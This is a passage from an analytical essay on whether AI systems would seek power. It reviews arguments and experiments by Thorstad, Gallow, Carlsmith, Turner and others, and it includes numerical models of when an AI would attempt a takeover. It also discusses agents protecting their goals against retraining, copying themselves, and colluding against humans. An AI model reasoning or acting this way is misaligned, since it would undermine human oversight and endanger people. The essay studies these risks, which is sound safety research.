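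I think a defender would do better to answer that real agents could usually put off the choice. Suppose the agent can still enter Dreamland from the room whenever it likes. The room then gives it access to all twelve states, and Dreamland to only nine. A patient agent can't lose by going to the room first, and it gains whenever its favourite state is outside Dreamland. This restores only a weak reason to stay out of Dreamland. The agent's favourite state is in Dreamland three times out of four, and in those cases it gains nothing by waiting, so even a small reward for going in at once would persuade it.

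### Values an agent could easily have had

The theorem is based on counting shuffled versions of an agent's values, but the agent acts on the values it actually has. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. We can assign these values to the actions in 24 ways, and in 18 of them a crime comes out best. The same proportion favoured the room over shutdown in the original corridor, but nobody would conclude that Thorstad is likely to commit a crime, or that he was lucky to turn out as he did. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making him any more dangerous.

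The shuffled versions matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. A defender can fairly point out that we know roughly how people come to have decent values, and have seen it happen billions of times, but have no such record for superintelligent systems. This shows how little we know about which goals training will produce, not that it produces them at random. Krakovna and Kramar's approach at least addresses the right question, because it considers only goals that fit the training.

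Thorstad thinks training would have to go very badly wrong to produce a catastrophe. Some misalignment is likely, but a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned without threatening anyone. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about humans losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that loss.

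This could happen if designers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a much worse case, where people tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model. It refused and wrote that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. He takes this as a sign that systems trained on human language are less likely to misread instructions so badly. He is similarly unconvinced by cases where systems learn the wrong goal from good rewards, because the known examples are far less severe than the argument requires and many involve very simple agents.

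GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it could recognise a monstrous reading of an instruction, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task, because the model lost nothing by refusing in conversation. In his earlier paper, Thorstad himself distinguishes understanding that something is wrong from being motivated by it. He also complains that the theorems treat agents as wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so. A defender of the power-seeking argument doesn't need to assume that the agent is foolish, though. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a system could understand those reasons perfectly and not care. The defender still needs an argument that training is likely to produce such a system, and the theorems don't provide one.

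### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, would have random desires, and asks what we could then predict. In his model, a "world" is a complete way things could turn out, including Sia's choices, and her desires give each world a number for how much she likes it. We have no reason to expect one world to satisfy her more than another. Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes the others.

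On these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer hacking into a bank to writing a poem as the reverse, and the same is true of any other two acts. With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be her top choice. But in a single decision between three acts, each has at least a one-in-four chance of being chosen, so we can't rule any of them out.

Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act is certain to lead to a particular world, while two others could each lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. The value of an uncertain act is the average of four random numbers, and such averages tend to be closer to the middle than single numbers are. The certain act is therefore more likely than either of the others to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. If the numbers follow a bell curve,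 Sia will choose the certain act about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent.

Sia also tends to favour choices that lead to more choices. Suppose someone offers her a different prize each day for ten days. She can take only one, and if she waits until the tenth day, she must take that day's prize. She has ten possible plans, and nine of them begin with waiting. If each plan leaves as much to chance as the others, she will wait on the first day with probability 9/10. She has this tendency whether she commits to a whole plan at the start or decides afresh each day, though the reasons differ.

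Finally, she will often prefer to keep her desires. Suppose she will choose between tea and coffee tomorrow, but can change her desires tonight so that she is sure to choose tea. If she keeps them, she will get whichever drink she now prefers. She might also care about the change itself, so we draw separate values for tea with her old desires, coffee with her old desires, and tea with new ones. If all three values come from the same distribution, keeping her desires gets her the best outcome with probability 2/3.

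Pursuing power or resources is not among these tendencies. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or better technology generally leaves less to chance, and becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, since Sia can't know in advance what she would decide afterwards. Having more choices later also isn't the same as having power or even surviving. He imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With at most five rounds, she has six possible plans, because she can take the safe option in any one of the rounds or never take it. Five of the six begin with pulling the trigger. Removing humans might also leave her with fewer choices, because other people tend to force decisions on us.

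Even if a tendency makes an act more likely, the act may still be improbable. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

The roulette example shows that seeking choices and seeking survival can require different actions. But it depends on a rule that the safe option ends the game, whereas in ordinary life staying safe usually lets people make more choices. Gallow's claim that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans also allows Sia to be much more likely to prefer one kind of plan to another. Sia is as likely to prefer taking the first prize as waiting for the fourth, but nine in ten plans involve waiting. If acquiring technology early on gives an agent many more things to do later, acquiring it will be more likely for the same reason. Gallow can answer that such plans may also leave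 more to chance, which counts against them, but his results don't establish which effect would be larger.

The assumption I find hardest to accept is that how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes similar ones. If a real agent prefers 900 paperclips to 800, we would expect it to prefer 1,000 to 900. In Gallow's model, learning that Sia prefers 900 to 800 makes it less likely that she prefers 1,000 to 900, because it suggests that she values 900 highly. If all three values come from the same distribution, the chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3. And because a world includes everything Sia did to bring it about, she is as likely to detest having acquired power as to enjoy it, whatever she could do with it. This is reasonable if we know nothing about her, but less reasonable for a system that developers have trained to get results and that has no particular feelings about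 how it gets them. Gallow himself concludes that we need empirical work on which desires AI systems will have, if they have any.

### Would an agent protect its goals?

Gallow finds the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. It bears on power because an agent that wants to keep its goals has a reason to stop people from retraining it. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't give an agent this reason.

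In one of their examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. On Monday nobody offered Ronya cake, and on Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she seems never to have been irrational.

In an online discussion with Southan, a critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and pressing the button is a necessary means to that. According to the paper, however, it isn't irrational to set yourself up to fail at a goal, as long as you will no longer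 have the goal when the failure comes.

I find the critic more persuasive, at least about goals like Marian's. On the first day she wants a blue wall, and losing interest in it won't make the wall blue. Or suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible over the next ten days and can make ten a day. It will make 100 if it keeps the goal but only 10 if it switches to baking cakes after the first day, which is much worse by the goal it has when it decides. An agent that judged each day by the goal it had that day would see no loss in switching. But as another participant in the discussion pointed out, such an agent would like to give itself very easy goals.

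The paper's claim is narrower than its title may suggest. Southan argues only that it wouldn't be instrumentally irrational for AI systems to abandon their goals, not that they will. He finds it plausible that developers will build systems that judge the future by their present values, as humans roughly do, and that these systems would protect their goals. But he objects that this prediction relies on knowing what the systems are like, while the convergence thesis was meant to cover even very alien minds.

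### Comparing power with the alternative

Carlsmith now thinks discussions of convergence, including some of his own earlier work, were too vague about when seeking power would make sense for an agent. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he asks what would have to be true for an AI system to seek power in ways its designers did not intend.

Some of his conditions concern agency. The system has to be able to make plans and choose between them, and its behaviour has to come from that planning. A language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their predicted effects. The system also has to stick to its plan, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. And it has to consider seizing power. Many employees have never thought about embezzling from their company, though most would reject the idea if they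 did.

The system also has to care, at least a little, about what happens in the world as a result of its actions. This condition is easy to overlook because we tend to think of every goal as something an agent can bring about more or less of. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If it means making the goal more likely to come about, power will often help. But someone whose aim is never to tell a lie can achieve it without power over other people. Carlsmith adds that the agent has to care about outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. If a coding task is due in ten minutes, the agent may not have time to break into another computer, however useful the extra capacity would be.

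An agent that meets all these conditions still has to prefer its best plan for seizing power to its best alternative. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but would have to go on the run afterwards. Her decision depends partly on how satisfied she is with her present life, including her job and salary. It also depends on her ambition (how much she wants $10 million on those terms) and her inhibition about lying and stealing. She may also have a strong aversion to failure, since failing could mean prison.

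Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on these factors, but a made-up example shows how they interact. Suppose that power is worth 1 to an AI system, that its dislike of what it would have to do to get power takes away 0.2, and that a failed attempt is worth 0. An attempt with probability p of success is then worth 0.8p. If the system's lawful alternative is worth 0.6, it should try only if p is above 75 per cent. If the alternative is worth 0.1, p only has to be above 12.5 per cent.

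If failure is worth −0.4, perhaps because the developers would retrain the system, the thresholds rise to about 83 and 42 per cent. If instead the inhibition takes away 0.5, success is worth only 0.5, and a system with an alternative worth 0.6 won't try even if it is certain to succeed.

Developers can therefore reduce the danger without giving a system perfect values or making it powerless. They can change what it wants, or change what it can do and the consequences of doing it. Carlsmith points out that societies control crime in both ways, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult.

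He expects AI companies to build systems that meet most of the conditions on agency and motivation, because a good artificial employee would need to meet them. He is much less sure whether such systems would have sufficient reason to seize power.

### Limited goals and an aversion to power

A system with a limited goal may have little to gain by seizing power. Gallow notes that if Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, amassing resources would just delay the milk. In the numerical example, suppose a system can get 0.95 of what it wants by lawful means. If its inhibition subtracts 0.2 from the value of seizing power, it has no reason to seize power even if it is sure to succeed. Without the inhibition, and with failure still worth 0, it would need a better than 95 per cent chance of success.

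Goals can also be limited in time. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the indefinite future, and thinks many useful tasks are too short to make a large-scale grab for resources worthwhile. But people will want help with longer projects too, such as growing a company over five years. And a system might acquire a long-term concern that nobody intended. For instance, if developers train it to be harmless, it may come to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

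Developers could try to make a system averse to having power, not just to lying or stealing to get it. Suppose this aversion takes another 0.5 off the value of success, leaving 0.3. The system with a lawful option worth 0.6 will then never try, and the one whose lawful option is worth 0.1 will need a chance above one in three. But useful work often involves some power. Carlsmith notes that a system running a company can't be averse to all of it. It would have to dislike only the kinds its designers did not intend, so they would have to teach it the difference.

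### When taking over would be easy

All these restraints might matter little to a system with an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Carlsmith reconstructs the traditional argument for expecting AI takeover along these lines. If the system is almost certain to succeed, it hardly needs to consider how bad failure would be. If it can take over in many ways, it can probably find one that it doesn't much mind. Suppose its chance of success is 99 per cent and the inhibition cost drops to 0.01. If failure is again worth 0, an attempt is worth about 0.98, more than even the lawful option at 0.95. The system would then prefer to take power even if power were only slightly useful to it. Tarsney's result that near-absolute power would tempt most agents also supports this conclusion.

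The argument assumes that taking over is easy and that there are many routes to it. Carlsmith expects these to go together, but the first could be true without the second. A system might have only one route, which was sure to work but required killing people, and refuse to use it. Even with many routes, a system can get around its inhibitions only if they are narrow. A system that won't tell lies might still mislead people with true statements, but one that won't do anything its overseers would object to at the time has far fewer options. Carlsmith suspects that designers with good control over a system's inhibitions could block most of the routes. An aversion to having power would apply to every route, so the system couldn't get around it by finding another.

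It is also uncertain whether any system would have such an advantage. Carlsmith finds this disturbingly plausible if AI capabilities advance extremely fast, but far from obvious. By the time the first superintelligent system arrives, developers may have used slightly weaker systems to improve their security and monitoring, and other companies will probably have powerful systems of their own.

This protection depends on AI systems that might seek power themselves. Several of them could cooperate against humans, or each could independently stop following instructions. Carlsmith thinks this kind of vulnerability will be much harder to avoid than a single dominant system. But systems with different goals would have to share any power they gained by cooperating, so each would get less. If two of them split power worth 1 equally, and each still had an inhibition cost of 0.2, success would be worth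 0.3 to each. A system that could get 0.6 by lawful means would refuse to join, while one that could get only 0.1 would join if it thought the chance of success was better than one in three.

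## Could an AI come to want power for its own sake?

Gallow's and Thorstad's objections apply to agents that see power as a means, since such an agent may decide that the drawbacks of pursuing power outweigh its benefits. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have a reason to pursue it even when it served no other goal. Humans sometimes come to want a means for its own sake. AI systems might do so because of how people train them, because they learn from human writing, or because designers reward them for having power.

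### People who came to want the means

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than a pile of shiny stones, except for what it can buy. Yet many people come to want money for itself. They can want to have it more than they want to spend it, and this desire can keep growing even as they lose interest in the things it buys. Mill thinks much the same happens with power and fame. Power helps people get so many other things that they come to associate it with those things and want it directly, sometimes more than anything else. He adds that power, unlike money, seems to give some pleasure immediately. People may therefore have wanted power partly for its own sake from the start.

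Mill also believed that people desire only happiness, so he had to say that money becomes part of a miser's happiness. G. E. Moore objects in *Hedonism* that Mill can't consistently say both that people want money for itself and that they want nothing but pleasure. But the observation about misers can be true whether or not Moore's objection succeeds. An AI system could also come to pursue a means as an end without enjoying it, if something in its training had the same effect as association in Mill's account.

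In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) based a general theory on this kind of change. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. A businessman who has been financially secure for years may ruin his health, or even lose his fortune, to carry on his plans. These cases are suggestive, but the businessman might be working for the respect of his colleagues, in which case business is still a means.

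William McDougall, another psychologist, had asked why walking and getting dressed don't become powerful drives, given how much we practise them. Allport answered that only unfinished skills drive us. A learner may be eager to master driving, but an experienced driver uses the car to get somewhere. Scholarship and craftsmanship can hold a person's interest for life because nobody completes them. On this account power is a good candidate for a lasting motive, since there is nearly always more of it to get. But most means, like walking and getting dressed, never become ends, so we need a reason to expect that power would be an exception in AI systems.

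### Actions that training strengthens

Alex Turner, who led the work on optimal policies, offers such a reason in a later argument, posted under the name TurnTrout. He assumes that people will set up AI systems to carry out tasks autonomously and reliably, and that this process will strengthen whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably and make it carry over to new situations. Both assumptions seem safe, since an unreliable agent is of little use.

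He then claims that many tasks involve seeking power, and that the system will complete them by seeking it. This is plausible if "power" has its broad sense. An agent needs a password to repair a server, and money to start a business. Far fewer tasks require control over other people, or more resources than the task uses up. Turner infers from these premises that training will repeatedly strengthen actions that gain power.

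Turner's last premise is that there is "a decent chance" that the strengthened circuits will prioritize gaining power for the AI's own sake, not just for the user's benefit. If that is right, there is a decent chance that the system will seek power for itself whenever it can. He imagines mild cases, such as a system that always reserves a little more computing capacity than it needs, and more serious ones, such as one that copies itself to another machine in case something happens to the original.

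This last premise combines the question of whom the power is for with the question of whether it is a means. A system might skim money from its user as a means of paying for more experiments. Another might keep adding money to its user's account long after the user needed it, and that system would be treating money as an end even though it kept none for itself.

The premise also needs support, because training could instead strengthen a tendency to take only what the task requires. Suppose a system trains on 1,000 tasks worth one point each, and 990 of them need extra processors. If waste isn't penalized, the system can score 1,000 either by taking extra processors only when it needs them or by always taking them. With a penalty of 0.1 points each time it takes them unnecessarily, always taking them scores 999, which is only slightly worse. But if only half the tasks need extra processors,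 the same penalty reduces that score to 950. Whether training produces a general preference for having processors therefore depends partly on how often taking them is wasteful and how large the penalty is.

### Keys, chests and ladders

In one experiment, a simple agent came to seek something that had been useful in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to move through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only thing that earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were nearly always worth picking up. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

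In the new mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though the detours delayed its reward and half the keys could never open anything. Sometimes it saw the picture of its own collected keys in the corner of the screen and spent the rest of the game trying to reach them. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

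They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. They suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows the ambiguity by comparing the goal of opening chests with a goal that also rewards keys. The two goals lead to similar behaviour in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but the goal that rewards keys leads to long detours in most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests.

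Keys were the only resource in that small world. Power might play a similar part in a larger one, because gaining access or money is a visible step towards finishing many tasks. However, the agent was a small network trained from scratch on a video game, and another experiment suggests that the problem can be fairly easy to reduce. In that experiment, a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the trained agent usually ran to the end even after the researchers moved the coin. When they placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it.

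In these experiments the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong lesson from it. A reward can also be wrong because it is given for a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. Developers often use people's choices to estimate what to reward an AI system for, and common methods assume that people choose what is immediately rewarding. Developers using such a method would conclude that Alice enjoys vegetables, even if she eats them only for her health.

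Marklund and colleagues prove that a small mistake of this kind can have severe effects in a simple model. Suppose an agent waits 98 steps on average with no reward, spends one step at a halfway point with a reward of -1, spends one step at a goal with a reward of 100, and then goes back to waiting. It earns an average of 0.99 per step. Now suppose the learned reward at the halfway point is 5 because that point leads to the goal. Under the learned reward, going round the whole cycle earns an average of (5 + 100)/100, or 1.05 per step, but staying at the halfway point earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay there and never reach the goal. Its true reward is then -1 per step, the worst possible result. A learned reward of just over 1 at the halfway point would be enough to cause this.

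The pattern has appeared in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. One agent, trained on a reward learned from human feedback, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Similarly, if people who rate an AI assistant's work approve of it whenever it gains funds or access, a learned reward could come to favour having funds or access.

Marklund and colleagues also apply the idea to self-preservation. If people want a system to shut down and the learned reward gives credit for each step towards shutting down, the system may stay on to keep taking those steps. They describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself, but that seems wrong, because the system stays on to collect more reward. Survival is still a means to approaching shutdown, which has become the end.

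### Motives learned from human writing

A language model learns by predicting human text, and people have written a lot about wanting power. To predict what an ambitious minister in a novel will say next, a model has to capture something about ambition. It might then draw on this when it acts as an agent. But predicting a motive isn't the same as having it, and a model that writes good lines for a miser may have no tendency to hoard. Human writing also includes hermits, contented villagers and many warnings about power. Anyone making this argument has to explain why ambition in particular would carry over from the text into the model's own choices.

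*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to move through a small grid to a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now did nothing. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, but three-quarters of the mistaken moves went towards the key.

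In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, compared with the roughly 50 per cent we would expect if it had no preference between the paths. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same grid without the key.

The model received no reward for picking up keys in these grids. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions. If they are right, a language model was drawn to something that is useful in other settings even though it was useless here. But the instructions also explained the symbols for the key and the door, which may have suggested that the key mattered. A weak attraction to keys is also very different from a desire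 for power.

### Rewarding an agent for its influence

Designers can also reward power directly. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes a measure called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. For an agent in state s, the formula is

Empowerment(s) = the maximum of I(A; S′ | s)

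where A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the state the agent ends up in. I is the mutual information between them, measured in bits, which is how much knowing the actions tells us about the resulting state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could assign probabilities to its action sequences.

If each action has only one possible result in each state, an agent that can reach k different states in n steps has an empowerment of log₂ k, so each doubling of the number of states adds one bit. Suppose an agent is in a corridor five squares long and can move left, move right or stay where it is. In two steps, it can reach three squares from either end, which gives an empowerment of about 1.58 bits. From the middle it can reach all five, which gives about 2.32 bits. If its controls broke and every action sent it to a random square, it would still visit all five squares, but its empowerment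 would be zero because its choices would not affect where it went.

An agent that maximises empowerment will walk to the middle of the corridor, although there is nothing there. If someone added a key to a door that increased the number of places within reach from 5 to 16, the agent would have a reason to fetch it, because its empowerment would rise to 4 bits whatever lay behind the door. This is about as clear a case of pursuing power for its own sake as we could build. Without the key, though, the agent has no reason to move again once it reaches the middle, because its empowerment is already as high as it can be in this corridor.

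*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) says the measure was meant to unify drives as different as accumulating money, leading a gang and staying healthy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how to use it as a reward for training. But the experiments tend to be modest, because the calculation grows quickly with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. For example, the agent in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) looked only five steps ahead in a grid of rooms, so anything that would take six steps to gain didn't affect its choices.

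A designer could instead measure someone else's power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates empowerment for a human who shares an environment with a robot, and treats the robot's behaviour as part of that environment. A robot rewarded for raising this number would have the human's power as its goal, although some power of its own might still be useful as a means to that goal.

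### Is a built-in drive any different?

Commenting on Alex Turner's post, Gwern doubts that the idea of "intrinsic" power-seeking adds anything to that of instrumental power-seeking. Turner had predicted that agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that in unfamiliar situations they would seek power without any apparent larger plan. Gwern thinks that both predictions have already come true and that we should expect them of any flexible agent. An agent that faces varied tasks benefits from keeping some savings or buying a little extra computing capacity, even without a specific use in mind. People buy insurance for the same reason, and an agent that never took such precautions would perform poorly.

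Gwern also argues that reasoning about means has to stop somewhere. At some level of description, part of the agent just acts, without considering whether the action is worthwhile. We could say that a muscle "intrinsically" wants to contract when a nerve signals it, but the movement still serves the person's purposes. In the same way, an agent could contain circuits that pursue power automatically, even if the agent as a whole seeks it as a means.

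Another participant passed this objection on to Turner and posted a paraphrase of his reply. Turner said he meant the opposite. In his view, the agent as a whole has the intrinsic desire, and the circuits are parts of the mechanism, not little agents with desires of their own. He added that the circuits don't seek power to serve some broader plan, because no such plan need exist. Another commenter still thought this sounded instrumental, and suggested that the agent would merely be biased towards seeking too much power because seeking power had usually worked.

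Gwern is right that a drive can be automatic and still serve a purpose, and that the usefulness of power may explain why training produced it. But these points concern how the drive works and where it came from, while Turner's claim is about what happens when the power stops being useful. If an agent would give up its extra processors on learning that they could never help, it wanted them as a means, even if it acquired them automatically. If it would keep them anyway, and even sacrifice other goals to do so, we can no longer predict its behaviour by treating the drive as instrumental.

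The commenter's word "bias" seems to fit many of the cases between these two. There may also be no single answer to what an agent wants. The agent in the coin game had one network that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, the estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

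### How to tell the two apart

As with the agent that collected shields, we can check whether a system still seeks power when power can't help with the task. Arghal and colleagues ran a test like this when they removed the door and left the key. We can also watch what the system does after it finishes the task, or offer it an easier way to get the same result. Suppose it needs the answer to a calculation and can either take control of a hundred processors or accept the finished answer without giving anything up. If it wants processors only as a means, it should accept the answer. We could also gradually increase what it must give up to get the processors, and see when it stops choosing them.

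Habit complicates all of these tests. Allport cites experiments in which rats that learned a habit when hungry often kept it up when full, and rats trained on a long path kept using it for a time after learning a short one. He took this as evidence that motives become independent, but a habit wearing off would look much the same. Mill noted that people may keep doing something out of habit after they stop desiring it. Blocking the agent's usual route to power, as in the earlier example with the keys, helps to tell a habit from a desire.

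| Situation | Power as a means | Power as an end | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power can't help with the task | Leaves it alone | Takes it, even at some cost | Takes it if the setting is familiar |
| The task is finished | Stops | Continues | May continue for a while |
| A cheaper means is available | Switches | Keeps seeking power | Switches slowly |
| The usual route to power is blocked | Finds another if the task needs it | Finds another | Gets stuck |

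Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal way to separate goals from habits. They compare how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a fixed rule for responding to what is in front of it. In tests on artificial paths in a grid, the method assigned a probability above 99.9 per cent that a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and about 7 per cent for a path that mostly wandered. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

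We also need to know what the agent believes. An agent that picks up a useless key may think there is a door somewhere. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. In grids without keys, an average of 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct in the grid the probe reconstructed. An agent that keeps processors after finishing its task may likewise expect another task, or may be rechecking its work, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips. A fair test would have to rule out these reasons. A capable agent that wanted power might also turn it down if it recognised the test, so behaviour alone may never be conclusive.

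### Why the difference matters for prevention

If a system wants power only as a means, designers can make power less useful to it by giving it everything the task requires, keeping its goals short-term, or making sure it has good lawful options. These measures work less well if it wants power as an end. In the earlier numerical example, success was worth 0.8 to a system with inhibitions, so it had no reason to seize power if it could get 0.95 by lawful means. If the system also values power for its own sake at 0.5, success is worth 1.3. Assuming failure is still worth 0, it should then try to seize power when its chance of success is above about 73 per cent. Designers could still deter it, but they would need stronger inhibitions or better security.

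It would be better to prevent the desire from forming. Training could include many tasks where extra power doesn't help and taking it lowers the reward, much as a few randomly placed coins helped the agent in the coin game. Developers could also check whether they are rewarding systems merely for holding funds or access. But Turner points out that a system that gains power just to finish its task and one that gains it for its own sake may take the same actions, so rewarding those actions could strengthen either motive. He therefore hopes for methods that base feedback on what happens inside the model.

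Other writers think the difference hardly matters for the most capable systems. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that an AI might want to become larger or smarter as an end in itself. But it argues that a superintelligence would want more resources and better technology anyway, because these would help with its other goals. If so, a superintelligence without the intrinsic desire would still have ample reason to seek power. This reply depends on the convergence argument, though, and on the system having ambitious goals that more resources would always help to satisfy. A system that books train tickets has almost no use for power, so wanting power as an end would change its behavior much more.

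## Does relative fitness imply that there is never enough power?

The fitness argument starts with a claim about humans and other animals. In *The fundamental human value is power*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 March 2023, the biologist Paul J. Watson argues that they all have one basic value, power, which he describes as a drive to gain, keep and increase access to resources and security. He sees everything else that people value as a means to power that suits their circumstances. He adds that people can never have enough power, because reproductive fitness is a relative measure of success and "there is never enough fitness".

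Watson wrote the post as a warning about AI. He thinks an appetite for power is the most dangerous bias that developers could build into a system, knowingly or not, and he suggests that it may already have begun to pass into language models. He would like developers to cancel work on general AI for a long time and build specialised systems instead. But the warning depends on humans having such an appetite in the first place, and the post gives the reasoning from relative fitness in a single parenthesis. Written out in full, it needs something like these steps:

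1. Natural selection favours types that leave more offspring than their rivals, whatever the absolute number.
2. No amount of reproductive success is therefore enough, because more would always enlarge a type's share of the population.
3. Power increases reproductive success.
4. So no amount of power is enough for reproductive success.
5. Selection therefore gave humans an appetite for power that no amount can satisfy.
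6. AI systems that humans build and train on human writing may acquire the same appetite.

Thomas Hobbes reached a similar view of human desire two centuries before Darwin. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he attributes to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that lasts until they die. He argues that even people who would be content with moderate power seek more, because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. Kings therefore secure their position with laws at home and wars abroad. Once they have done so, some want fame, while others want ease, pleasure or admiration for their skill in some art.

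Hobbes treats power as a means and attributes the desire for more of it to insecurity. He adds that people who want ease, or who fear death, are inclined to obey a common ruler in return for protection. If he is right, a guarantee of safety should weaken many people's desire for power. The kind of appetite Watson describes would persist even if safety were guaranteed.

### What follows from relative fitness

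The first two steps of the argument are largely correct, and they follow from simple arithmetic. For any type in a population,

next share = present share × (the type's fitness ÷ average fitness)

where fitness is the average number of surviving offspring. Suppose that half of a population leaves 2.2 offspring each and the other half leaves 2.0, that offspring take after a single parent, and that the parents then die. The average is 2.1, so the more fertile type's share rises from 50 per cent to about 52.4 per cent. If good harvests double everyone's offspring, to 4.4 and 4.0, the share still rises to 52.4 per cent. After ten generations it will be about 72 per cent in either case.

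The same type would also spread in a population that was dying out. *Seeing the forest for the trees*, which tests genetic predictions for use in conservation, points out that changes in gene frequency can reflect only relative fitness. For example, if 500 animals leave 0.9 offspring each on average and another 500 leave 0.8, the population falls from 1,000 to 850, while the first type's share grows from 50 to 53 per cent.

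*Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* defines relative fitness as a type's next share of the population divided by its present share. The population average is always one, because the shares always add up to one. A type can therefore gain share only if another loses it. Once a type has taken over the whole population, its relative fitness is one, however many offspring its members leave, and a variant that leaves slightly more can displace it. In this sense Watson is right that there is never enough fitness.

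However, each further gain may be worth less than the one before. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, explains that this happens because a common type that does better also raises the average against which it is measured. Suppose two types are equally common and the second leaves 2 offspring. If the first leaves 4, its share rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If it leaves 6, its share rises to 75 per cent, and if it leaves 8, to 80 per cent. A type that starts at 1 per cent hardly affects the average, so the same numbers of offspring would take it to roughly 2, 3 and 4 per cent.

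Relative fitness also favours disabling rivals, but mainly in small groups or when the aggressor can take what the rival had. If ten individuals would each leave 2 offspring and one prevents another from breeding, the average falls to 1.8 and the aggressor's relative fitness rises from 1 to 1.11. The eight bystanders gain just as much without taking any risk. In a population of a thousand, the aggressor's relative fitness would rise only to 1.001, whereas leaving an extra 0.2 offspring would raise it to about 1.1.

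### Power has costs

Power can increase fitness, but more power does not always increase it further, because getting and keeping power can also reduce fitness. Suppose animals of some species leave 2 offspring if they never compete for rank. The first step up in rank adds 0.8 offspring, the second 0.4, the third 0.2 and the fourth 0.1, but each step also subtracts 0.3 through injuries and neglect of young. An animal that stops after two steps leaves 2.6 offspring, and one that climbs all four leaves 2.3. If both types start out equally common, the type that stops will make up 53 per cent of the next generation. Selection for relative fitness therefore favours animals that stop at two steps over those that climb more or fewer.

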